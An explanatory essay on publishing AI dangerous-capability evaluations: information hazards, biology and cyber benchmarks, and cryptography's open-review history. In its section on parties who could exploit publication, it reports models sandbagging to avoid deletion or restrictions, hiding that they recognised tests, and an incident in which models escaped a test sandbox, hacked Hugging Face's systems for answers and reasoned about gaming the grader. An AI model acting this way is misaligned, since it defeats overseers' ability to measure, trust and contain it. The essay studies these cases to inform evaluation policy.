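# Can AI safety evaluations be developed in the open without showing attackers what to try?

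## What is in a dangerous-capability evaluation, and who could misuse it?

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Typical subjects are biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. AI companies run many of these tests before they release a new model, and the results feed into real decisions. As O’Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*, the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie release, monitoring and safeguards to risk thresholds, and evaluations inform the judgement of whether a model has reached one. (A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers.)

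Companies publish some of their work on dangerous-capability evaluations and withhold the rest. Publishing lets outsiders catch mistakes and gives the public some reason to believe a company that calls its model safe. But a good test of whether a model can help an attacker contains a fair amount of thinking about how to carry out an attack. How much a company can safely publish depends on the part of the test and on who might misuse it.

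### What the tests measure

How dangerous a model's skill is depends on who uses it and what they already have. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, compares an attacker's progress to climbing a ladder. Every would-be attacker starts with some rungs in place, such as money, training and equipment. A model may add more, and the harm becomes possible at a certain height. For example, a model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges, so a novice who learns the theory stays about as far from a bomb as before, while a state with a nuclear industry might get somewhat closer. A useful evaluation therefore measures how much closer a model brings a specified actor to a specified harm.

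Evaluators use four main methods. The cheapest is the question benchmark, a fixed set of questions that anyone can give to different models to compare their scores. An agent task gives the model tools and a goal, such as finding the flaw in a practice program, and the model works through the steps itself. (The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, classifies agent tasks as benchmarks.) In red teaming, people play the attacker and adapt their approach as the model responds, often to find out whether its safeguards hold. An uplift study measures how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with conventional tools, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls harmful capability uplift.

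Uplift studies are slow and expensive, but they can contradict benchmark results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on five proxy tasks, which are harmless but need the same skills as a dangerous task, in this case producing a virus. Half had the internet, and the other half also had leading models of the day with the safety filters off. In the AI group, 5.2% (four people) finished the core sequence, compared with 6.6% (five people) in the internet group, even though models of that generation already scored higher than experts on written biology benchmarks.

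Although the trial's main result was null, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled estimate put the benefit at about 1.4-fold, with a range (0.74 to 2.62) that includes both no benefit and more than a doubling. Only nine participants finished in total, so the trial was unlikely to detect a modest effect, and its models are now well over a year old. CSIS cites another study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. However, being able to write a protocol doesn't mean being able to carry it out. This is presumably why developers combine methods. Anthropic's April 2026 report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, for example, lists expert red teaming, two uplift trials and automated tests.

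### One test, taken apart

The details of real test items are hazardous, so a harmless example is better for explaining them. Suppose that a well-risen loaf of bread were catastrophic, and that an evaluator wanted to know whether a model could help a novice rescue dough that had failed to ferment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 things that a company should report about a chemical or biological benchmark, and most parts of the bread test correspond to something on that list.

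The evaluator begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, the steps they would take, and which steps they would find hardest. For baking bread, it might describe a home cook with no training, an ordinary oven and dried yeast. This person can mix and bake with little trouble, but gives up when the dough doesn't rise and they can't work out why. The threat model contains no instructions, but it does give readers an expert's opinion of where the difficulty lies. Someone about to spend their savings on a better oven would learn that the oven isn't the main obstacle.

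The evaluation also contains tasks. A task might be to work out what went wrong, and whether the dough can be saved, when a cook heats milk until it steams, stirs in the yeast at once, makes a dough, and finds three hours later that it hasn't risen. A single question like this reveals little, but two hundred of them, written by bakers to cover every common way for a dough to fail, would together show a novice what to study.

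The answer key explains that the hot milk killed the yeast, and that the cook should start fresh yeast in lukewarm water and knead it in. The key is the part that most obviously needs protection. *Hashmarks*, a proposal for hiding benchmark answers by cryptographic means, points out that questions published with their correct solutions would make a public "FAQ" on the subject. The grading rule might award a point for the cause, a point for the remedy, and nothing for advice to wait longer. Grading rules also reveal useful information, since they record which mistakes ruin the result and which don't matter.

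Elicitation means getting the model to perform as well as it can, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts and extra training. To test a model's knowledge of bread baking, for example, an evaluator might supply photographs of the dough and a searchable baking manual, allow ten tries per question, and use a version of the model that never refuses baking questions. Under OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), elicitation aims to approximate everything that the adversary in the threat model could extract, and any one attempt is treated as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Readers of a good write-up of elicitation learn how to get more out of the same model, and they can apply the same methods to other subjects, including dangerous ones.

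An agent task also needs an environment for the model to act in. This might be a simulated kitchen, software in which the model sets temperatures, adds ingredients and sees whether the dough rises. Anyone who downloads it can have a model practise the task and get each attempt scored automatically, which is as useful for training a model to do the task as for testing whether it can.

Results are mostly numbers, but they can still help an attacker choose a model. A table in which one model rescues 85% of doughs and its rivals 40% shows which model to use, and a breakdown by type of failure shows when to trust it and when to ask a baker instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* asks evaluators not to draw undue attention to models that are good at producing harmful information and have weak safeguards. Full transcripts are more dangerous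 to publish, since each one contains a question, the model's answer and the prompting that produced it.

Finally, someone has to decide what score would matter. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, the evaluator commits in advance to a cut-off of 60%, the score of a novice with a science background. A lower score counts as strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, while a higher one only calls for more testing. Real thresholds require more judgement. In its June 2026 report on Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as capable of helping with known kinds of chemical and biological weapon. It judged that the model fell short of the threshold for novel ones, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Someone trying to build a weapon would learn little from a threshold, which is of more interest to anyone who wants a model to pass.

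### How true information does harm

Evaluators describe these leaks using terms from *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). An information hazard is a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom lists many types, three of which are relevant to evaluations.

A data hazard is specific how-to information, such as a blueprint, a genetic sequence or, in the bread test, the answer key. An idea hazard is a general notion from which a capable person could work out the rest, such as the thought that a dead dough is worth rescuing with fresh yeast when most people would throw it away. Drawing attention to ideas or data can create an attention hazard even when they are already public. Bostrom reasons that because there are countless ways to do harm, an adversary faces "a vast search task", and anything that narrows the search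 helps. This is a problem for evaluators, because the better defenders identify their own greatest vulnerabilities, the more their conclusions narrow that search.

These hazards need different remedies. Redacting the answer key removes a data hazard but not the attention hazards, since the threat model still identifies yeast as the hard part and the results still show which model to ask. The argument that "it's all in the library anyway" is a decent reply to a worry about data but a poor one to a worry about attention. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable, so redacting one line of a threat model is a fairly strong hint that the line matters.

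Bostrom explicitly declines to estimate how common or serious these hazards are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. His typology is therefore a reason to check an evaluation for attention hazards, but it does not by itself justify keeping the evaluation closed.

### Three parties who could exploit publication

The obvious worry is a malicious user who wants to use the evaluation's contents to cause harm. To guard against this person, the evaluator would withhold the answers, the detailed elicitation methods, the full threat model and perhaps the name of the most helpful model. The public report could still include the number of questions, their writers' qualifications and how graders settled disagreements.

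Developers could also misuse the questions. A company that needs its model to stay under a threshold could train it to fail or refuse those exact questions while leaving the underlying skill intact. McCaslin and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars. Accidental contamination, where test material gets into the training data, inflates the score instead. A developer can obtain the questions even if they are never published. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator who tests a model through the developer's own service hands over every prompt in plain text.

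*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how well safeguards resist attack, gives two reasons for withholding exact prompts: releasing them may make misuse easier, and it makes it harder to establish that nobody trained on them. Only the second reason applies to the bread test, whose questions are harmless but would still have to be kept from the company whose model is being tested. When a finding is truly dangerous, that company is usually among the first who should see it, so that it can repair the safeguard. The best check on a developer that makes only a weak attempt to elicit dangerous capabilities is to make it publish how hard it tried, but those details would also be useful to a malicious user.

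The model being tested could also misuse published material, which can reach it through its training data or through the internet during the test. Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In UK government testing that O'Brien cites, Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time and disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A model that recognises a test may sandbag, or deliberately underperform. O'Brien describes a chemistry test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a note that high-scoring models would be deleted, worked out the right answers, and submitted a failing score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes experiments in which models scored lower after learning that high scores would bring restrictions. Researchers had planted the incentive in these cases, so they show that sandbagging can happen but give little indication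 of how often it does. A low score also doesn't show who is responsible for it. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) notes that either the model "or its handlers" can shape the score.

A less contrived case came in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the test's solutions. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the benchmark was freely available and that the models correctly guessed who held its solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that some models also read the benchmark's public paper and code and reasoned about how to satisfy the grader. In many cases they continued the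 attack for days after finding the right answer, because the published grading rule suggested that the answer alone would not count. OpenAI's version of the grader had no such rule, so continuing the attack gained them nothing.

To keep a model from gaming the evaluation, the evaluator would want to hide the grading code, the threshold and the consequences of crossing it, and anything that would let the model recognize the test. Hardly any of this information would help a human attacker cause harm.

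### The dispute over publishing

Advocates of openness point out that the developer often chooses the questions, decides how hard to try, sets the threshold and marks the result. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety when models appear to score well on biology and hacking tests, and that they share too little for outsiders to tell how far the tests understate the models' abilities. If a hidden test contains a mistake, it gives false reassurance about a weapon, and the people who could spot the mistake never see it. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects on long-term risks, summarises an argument that closed projects lose outside criticism, stop having to justify their decisions and grow wasteful, and that this harm builds up unnoticed because the benefits of secrecy are easier to see. Attackers,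 meanwhile, can experiment directly on a released model without reading any evaluation. Cryptographers expose their standards to public attack for much the same reasons. After the July break-in, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret".

Defenders of secrecy answer that a withheld threat model can still be published later, but publication can't be undone, which favours waiting when nobody is sure how dangerous the document is. The reply that attackers would work it out anyway assumes that they are clever. One argument in Nonlinear's collection is that a typical criminal or terrorist is no mastermind and may miss a fairly simple insight but still pick it up from someone else's paper. That insight may even be harder to come by than all the steps that follow it. Evaluations contain unusually many such insights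 because evaluators hire experts to supply them. Scrutiny depends more on how competent the readers are than on how many there are, so a wide readership adds little benefit to weigh against the risk of giving an attacker the one hint they lacked. Publication also spoils the test, because developers can then train on it and models can read it. The public may end up with a thoroughly checked evaluation that no longer measures anything, while its threat model remains available to attackers.

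## What do AI evaluators publish now, and what do they hold back?

Most evaluators describe their method and publish the scores, but show the questions only to a small circle of developers and researchers. But anyone can download one widely used set of biology questions, while OpenAI recently published the overall conclusion of a biology exercise without any of its specific findings. Tests of hacking skill are generally much more open than tests of biology.

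### WMDP

In March 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to develop (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024). They thought that companies' own tests were too private and too narrow for outside researchers to build on. They particularly wanted a public test for research on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model so that even a user who gets past its refusals can't retrieve it.

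WMDP sorts knowledge by hazard into three colours. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as the fact that ransomware is a kind of malware. Yellow is expert knowledge that someone would probably need to reach red, which is knowledge that would directly serve an attack. Every WMDP question is drawn from yellow. In the bread example, green might include the fact that yeast is alive, a yellow question might be about how temperature affects fermentation, and red would be the full procedure for rescuing a failed dough.

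A yellow question may cover earlier research that leads to hazardous research, a related but less sensitive topic, or one component of something that is dangerous only when assembled. The hope is that a model's score on these questions tracks its knowledge of red material, and that unlearning yellow material also removes much of that knowledge.

Li and colleagues immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts checked every question in those subjects. Lawyers also assessed the release against US export controls, which cover technical information about weapons as well as the weapons. The team published only part of its threat models, explaining that a public benchmark can't list every area of dual-use biology (biology with both good and harmful uses). They also added nothing beyond historical cases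 on how an attacker might release a pandemic pathogen.

The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions from the public set and used them privately to check whether the remaining questions were a fair proxy. Two open models scored about the same on both sets, before and after unlearning. This suggests that a test can leave out its most sensitive questions and still measure roughly the same thing, although two fairly small models are limited evidence. The comparison also can't show whether either set predicts what a person could do in a laboratory.

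The version now in use is smaller, with about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes WMDP as testing hazardous knowledge "in textbook-like fashion", which is part of what makes it safe to publish. Li and colleagues warn that only a low score means much, because a model may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan. The benchmark has become less informative because leading models no longer get the low scores that would be reassuring. By April 2025, OpenAI's o1 model was scoring about 87%, against 60% for human experts, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025).

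### The Virology Capabilities Test

To learn more, evaluators had to ask about practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and they were less willing to publish those questions. In April 2025, SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, and the Center for AI Safety presented the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. Each question describes a laboratory problem and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

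SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio removed any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own declared specialities. OpenAI's o3, now several generations old, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists when compared on the same questions.

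All of that is public, but the dataset isn't. SecureBio left out a small portion of virology that it judged "excessively hazardous", so nobody gets questions on those topics at all. The remaining questions circulate among developers. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks AI scores on the test, quotes a phrase from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5: "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". (A system card is the report that a developer publishes alongside a model.)

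This gives the companies a shared measure and keeps the questions away from casual readers, but outsiders have to take much on trust. SecureBio interprets the low expert average as a sign that individual virologists are worse than expected at identifying what their colleagues would agree on. A sceptic might suspect ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key, which only people with the dataset can check. SecureBio did notice a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the key.

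Even the size of the test varies between documents. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another developer's model, describes a full benchmark of 279 questions, of which 107 need no image. SecureBio's original version had 101 questions that needed no image. A reader comparing scores from the two versions can't tell how many questions they share.

SecureBio has built other tests that it has never made public. One is World Class Bio, which SecureBio describes as a test of very rare expert-level knowledge and which its *2025 in Review* lists among its "non-public benchmarks". The scores are still public, including some for models that their developers hadn't yet released. SecureBio's dashboard shows results on more than a dozen measures for models from nine companies.

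Tests of AI agents make the problem harder. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents a SecureBio benchmark for agents, recommends tasks that correspond to the successive steps of a pathway to harm, so that evaluators can estimate whether a model would complete the whole pathway. It also recommends "minimizing information hazards". These aims conflict, because a set of tasks that covers the whole pathway would also be the most useful set for an attacker to read.

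### Prompts without an answer key

Some tests avoid the most obvious hazard by having no answer key. BioTIER, another SecureBio benchmark, measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so graders check only whether the model supplied what the user asked for, not whether it was correct.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 prompts into three tiers of risk. The highest tier contains 249 prompts on narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and the paper recommends that models refuse these for practically everyone. The middle tier contains 149 prompts about research with notable potential for misuse, which models would answer only for verified scientists. The other 144 prompts cover harmless biology, including subjects close to the boundary, and are used to identify models that refuse too much.

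The paper contains the classification scheme, the grading method, nine sample prompts and the scores of 52 named models. The full set of prompts is available on request to organisations with a record in AI safety research. SecureBio withholds a separate set, which would help it detect whether a developer had trained on the shared prompts.

Marshall and colleagues also found a serious gap in existing safeguards: most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one theme in the highest tier. The paper reports the gap but replaces the theme's name with a code, "anonymized for safety". Evaluators with the full set can identify the gap and work on it, while other readers learn little more than that it exists. *BioDisclose* (2026) describes a similar compromise for a biomedical safety benchmark, whose makers remove operational detail from the examples but keep the labels and other harmless data so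 that other researchers can reproduce the statistics.

Published scores can be useful even when the prompts are private. SecureBio now reruns BioTIER regularly because companies keep adjusting safeguards after a model's release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the share of harmless prompts Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November, while its refusals of dangerous prompts barely changed. Four days later, Anthropic said in a system card for newer models that it had been reducing false alarms from its safety filters. Readers of SecureBio's dashboard could already see the change without seeing the prompts.

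The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark also has no answer key, but it measures how good and how dangerous a model's answers are. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,010 open-ended prompts that cover the science and the practical side of an attack. Many benchmark makers substitute a less dangerous organism for a notorious one, but Ackerman and colleagues use the real names because public information about the two kinds differs. Less is usually published on how to handle a tightly controlled pathogen in the laboratory, and more on its history as a weapon, so a model might do better or worse on the real organism than on its substitute. They argue that naming the organism is less hazardous when no answers come with the prompts. Two alternative versions leave blanks for the tester to fill in.

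Leaving out the answers means that grading the test takes a lot of expert time. In the pilot, 15 experts each rated roughly 200 to 400 responses for accuracy, completeness, novelty and safety, and for how likely a user would be to accept them. A computer can mark a multiple-choice test in minutes. Evaluators who want quick grading without red material therefore tend to use proxies, which are open to Ackerman and colleagues' objection. The private WMDP questions are some evidence that proxies work for factual knowledge, but that result may not carry over to practical troubleshooting.

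The two teams made opposite choices about naming models. Ackerman and colleagues tested a model that anyone can download, and withheld its name because it refused so few prompts that publicizing it might be an information hazard. Marshall and colleagues name every model in their ranking, down to one that refused only 5.6% of the dangerous prompts. The Frontier Model Forum's advice not to draw attention to capable models with weak safeguards supports withholding names. The argument for naming models is that developers have little reason to improve a score that nobody can trace to them. Marshall and colleagues hope that a public ranking will put pressure on developers to improve.

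Both choices are probably reasonable. Anyone can discover within minutes that a model seldom refuses, so a ranking of refusals reveals fairly little. The experts in the bacterial study were grading whether a model's answers were accurate, complete and dangerous, which would take an attacker much longer to discover.

### What the companies report

Developers combine public tests with private ones. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open-weight coding model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. Meta uses public tests such as WMDP for general knowledge and routine laboratory skills, and it classes VCT as a private test of dual-use capabilities. Other private tests, which it calls "high risk", cover the work that would lead to a harmful biological agent or a deliberate stand-in for one. Meta publishes scores for all these tests, along with the settings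 it used to get the best performance from each model.

Meta developed two of the high-risk tests with Frontier Design Group, a firm that also worked on the bacterial benchmark. For one of them, the designers identified 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of dangerous ones. Experts then wrote 60 detailed laboratory protocols, including variants, which became the basis for 400 multiple-choice questions. Meta keeps these questions private even though the organisms are low-risk, presumably because a good protocol for one of them would be mostly the same as a protocol for its dangerous counterpart.

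Meta concluded that its model performed at or below the level of similar open models and released it. Outsiders can repeat the comparison on the public tests, but they have to trust Meta's results on the private ones, which relate more directly to weapons.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes at length from OpenAI's system card, which describes two different kinds of private material. In one test, the model has to predict the outcomes of 21 biology experiments that academics ran in 2025 or 2026 and haven't yet published. The results may be harmless, but publishing them would risk putting the answers in models' training data.

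The other kind is dangerous in itself. OpenAI invited two experts in pandemic science to prompt a version of the model without guardrails for sensitive ideas about biological threats, using the vague wording that an adversary without specialist knowledge might try. It kept the details within the testing group, saying that publishing them could do harm "by drawing attention to harmful biological insights". This is the attention hazard that Bostrom described. OpenAI reported that the model struggled to come up with creative or novel threats. That is somewhat reassuring, but it's the judgement of two people, and nobody outside the group knows what they tried.

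A third exercise in the same system card put the model in charge of a simulated laboratory, where it had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a threshold for a worrying result. A company can also publish a threshold without its test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's commitment to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the queries are.

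Anthropic and Google DeepMind report their conclusions against thresholds they set themselves. As Marshall and colleagues summarise them, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.8 between its thresholds for known and novel biological weapons in May 2026, and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5 a month later. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did reach a lower alert threshold, and the company took precautions with both models.

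Many of the conclusions behind decisions to release models are tentative. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Readers need some detail about the tests to know whether a model did alarmingly well or the tests were too weak to settle the question.

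Research that might settle the question also faces limits. Lawyers have to check technical material against export controls before researchers can publish it, as they did for WMDP, and Marshall and colleagues point out that uplift studies face ethical constraints. Bengio and colleagues write that most risk management in the industry is still voluntary, so companies have a lot of freedom over what they disclose.

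### Why hacking tests are more open

Li and colleagues treated subjects differently within WMDP. They held back material on the final stage of a biological attack, but 1,455 of their 2,225 cybersecurity questions are about finding weaknesses and exploiting them, often the hardest part of a cyberattack. Only the biology and chemistry questions went through the additional expert checks.

Meta's cybersecurity tests are also mostly open to outsiders. One is Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions. Another uses ten machines from Hack The Box, an online platform where people practise breaking into computers. The exception is a private suite that Meta built itself, with 12 challenges on exploiting flaws in compiled programs.

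Security competition puzzles are already public when evaluators adopt them, so reusing them tells an attacker very little. Their targets are also artificial, and breaking into a practice machine gives nobody access to a bank, whereas a laboratory protocol that works in a test will usually work outside it. Security staff also need to know how attackers operate, and the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* points out that this knowledge helps defenders find and remove weaknesses. Fewer people in biology need detailed knowledge of weapons for defensive work, and they can't fix weaknesses in the human body the way security staff can fix software.

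These arguments apply better to puzzles than to working attacks on real software. Li and colleagues note that an attack on a valuable target can take experts years to write, but people with much less skill can use it once someone has packaged it. A test suite of such attacks would be about as sensitive as a biology answer key.

Evaluators also developed the habit of openness when models were poor hackers. None of the four models in Meta's report fully broke into any of the ten practice machines, but by July 2026 OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's real systems. Evaluators may well start treating their harder hacking tests more like biology tests.

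The table shows which parts of the main examples are public, shared or secret.

| Test | Questions or tasks | Answers and grading | Threat model | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Public, except 122 sensitive biology questions | Public | Public in part | Public |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Shared with major developers; most hazardous topics left out | Private | General scope public | Public |
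| BioTIER | Nine samples public; full set on request; hold-out set secret | Method public; no answer key | Themes public; one weak spot anonymised | Public, models named |
| Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark | Design public; names can be left blank | Rating scales public; no answer key | Structure public | Public, model not named |
| Meta's own biology tests | Private | Private | Types of work public | Public |
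| Expert red teaming of GPT-6.2 | Secret | Secret | General aim public | Overall verdict only |
| Cybench | Public | Pass or fail | Skill areas public | Public |

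## Why did open development make cryptographic standards trustworthy?

Advocates of open AI evaluations often cite cryptography as their model. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, in practice a string of random digits, can read it. Nobody knows how to prove that the ciphers in everyday use are secure. The best evidence that a cipher is secure is that capable people have tried hard to break it and failed, and they can only try properly if they know how it works.

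### A public method and a secret key

The guiding principle dates from 1883, when Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second, in the English version in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system must "not demand secrecy" and may fall into enemy hands without inconvenience. The third is that users can change the key at will. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put the second requirement more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used".

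The two requirements work together. Thousands of people may share one method, and replacing it can mean replacing all their equipment. A key is short, and each pair of correspondents can have their own and change it in moments. Sooner or later somebody will capture a machine, bribe a clerk or take a product apart, so a sensible designer assumes that the method will leak and makes security depend only on keeping the key secret.

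Kerckhoffs asked armies to choose ciphers that would stay secure even if published. An organisation can follow his principle and still keep its designs private, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) does with many military ciphers. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a well-built system makes an attacker's job harder. They object to relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works (security by obscurity) because it gives designers false confidence and cuts them off from criticism. The case for publishing therefore depends on whether outside critics find enough mistakes to outweigh the help that publication gives attackers.

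### The AES competition

In January 1997, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that it wanted a successor to the Data Encryption Standard (DES), whose keys were by then short enough to find by trying them all. NIST took public comments on the requirements and issued a formal call for entries in September. Entrants had to submit their full cipher, explain their design choices, estimate the cipher's strength against known attacks, and give up royalties if they won.

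NIST published 15 candidates in August 1998. The designers were also the keenest critics, since every rival's failure improved their own chances. Vincent Rijmen and Lars Knudsen, who had each helped to design other candidates, found weaknesses in LOKI97. Members of the Twofish team found weaknesses in FROG. Cryptographers quickly saw how to attack Deutsche Telekom's candidate, Magenta, when it was presented at the first conference.

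Stronger candidates needed a subtler test. These ciphers repeat a scrambling step, called a round, many times, and researchers usually start by attacking a version with fewer rounds. Members of the Twofish team and their colleagues found attacks on seven and eight rounds of Rijndael, a Belgian candidate that uses 10, 12 or 14 rounds depending on key length. Nobody could have used these attacks on real messages, but they gave NIST a rough idea of Rijndael's safety margin.

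In August 1999, NIST cut the field to five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. It asked for more attacks on them, and for speed tests on everything from smart cards to large computers. In October 2000 it chose Rijndael and published a long report explaining why. NIST thought Serpent had a larger safety margin, but Rijndael's looked adequate, and Rijndael ran fast on nearly all hardware. Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in November 2001.

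Anyone who doubted NIST's judgement could read the published attacks on the candidates and NIST's reasoning. Foreign governments also had less cause to suspect a back door in a cipher designed by two Belgians than in one designed by the NSA. However, the NSA examined the finalists too, and the cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the testing AES has withstood includes a substantial amount of the agency's unpublished work.

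### Late discoveries in the post-quantum competition

NIST used the same approach in 2016, when it called for cryptographic methods that would resist attacks by quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break the public-key cryptography that lets strangers on the internet agree on a key or check a signature. NIST accepted 69 candidates in 2017 and had narrowed them to seven finalists and eight alternates by July 2020.

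One of the finalists was Rainbow, a signature scheme whose basic design dated from 2005. In February 2022, Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. The attack recovered a secret key in about 53 hours at the lowest security level Rainbow's designers had proposed.

SIKE failed even later and more completely. NIST advanced it to a fourth round in July 2022, and Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke it within a month. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the attack took an hour on a laptop. The mathematical problem behind SIKE had been public since 2011, and the attack relied on a theorem from 1997 that few cryptographers knew.

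Neither break exposed anyone's messages. Google and Cloudflare had tried a version of SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they paired it with a conventional method, so an attacker would have had to break both. NIST dropped the two schemes and in 2024 issued standards based on other candidates, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

The competition exposed the flaws in both schemes, but uncomfortably late. Specialists had reviewed the schemes publicly for years, and the attacks needed almost no computing power. A cipher's survival is only as reassuring as the effort and knowledge of the people who have attacked it. SIKE also complicates the argument that the competence of reviewers matters more than their number. Nobody knew in advance that a fairly obscure theorem about curves would be decisive, so the organizers of a closed panel could not have known which reviewer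 to pick.

### Designs that outsiders couldn't fully examine

In 1993, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials recover the keys with legal authorisation. Its cipher, Skipjack, was a secret NSA design. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts examine it. They had only weeks, so they relied heavily on the NSA's analysis and ran some tests themselves. They reported no significant risk of a shortcut attack, and said that Skipjack's strength didn't depend on keeping it secret.

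They were right, but Skipjack's safety margin was small. The NSA declassified the cipher in 1998, and within a year Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had found an attack on 31 of its 32 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key. Nobody has published a practical attack on all 32.

The weakness was in the system around the cipher. Each message carried a field that let officials identify the chip and recover the key, and the receiving chip checked the field with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The user could then send strongly encrypted messages that the government couldn't read. The experts' published report had covered the cipher but not this part of the design.

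Dual_EC_DRBG, which generates random numbers that other programs use to make keys, was partly open. NIST published it in 2006 as one of several approved generators. The full method was public, but the NSA had supplied two constants without convincingly explaining where they came from. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret relation between them and used it to predict the generator's output. NIST kept the generator in its standard until after 2013, when press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden pointed to a deliberate NSA back door. In 2015, the equipment maker Juniper Networks found that unknown intruders had altered its firewall software, which used the generator, to insert their own constant.

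Outsiders found the flaw within about a year of publication, but their discovery made little difference for six years. Scrutiny improves a standard only if the people in charge of it respond. A designer can also hide something in a published design if the reasons for its details aren't published.

The radio system TETRA, which police forces and power companies use in many countries, is a clearer case against secrecy. The European standards body ETSI issued the standard in 1995 but gave the ciphers only to companies that signed confidentiality agreements. More than 25 years later, researchers at the Dutch firm Midnight Blue extracted the ciphers from a radio. In 2023 they reported that one cipher, TEA1, cut its 80-bit key down to 32 bits, so an ordinary computer could try every possible key in about a minute. Customers who had relied on the longer key could not have learned this from the published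 standard. ETSI later decided to publish the ciphers.

These cases are a biased sample because they include only closed designs that outsiders eventually saw. Secret ciphers that never leaked may be excellent, and the NSA evidently knows how to make a strong one.

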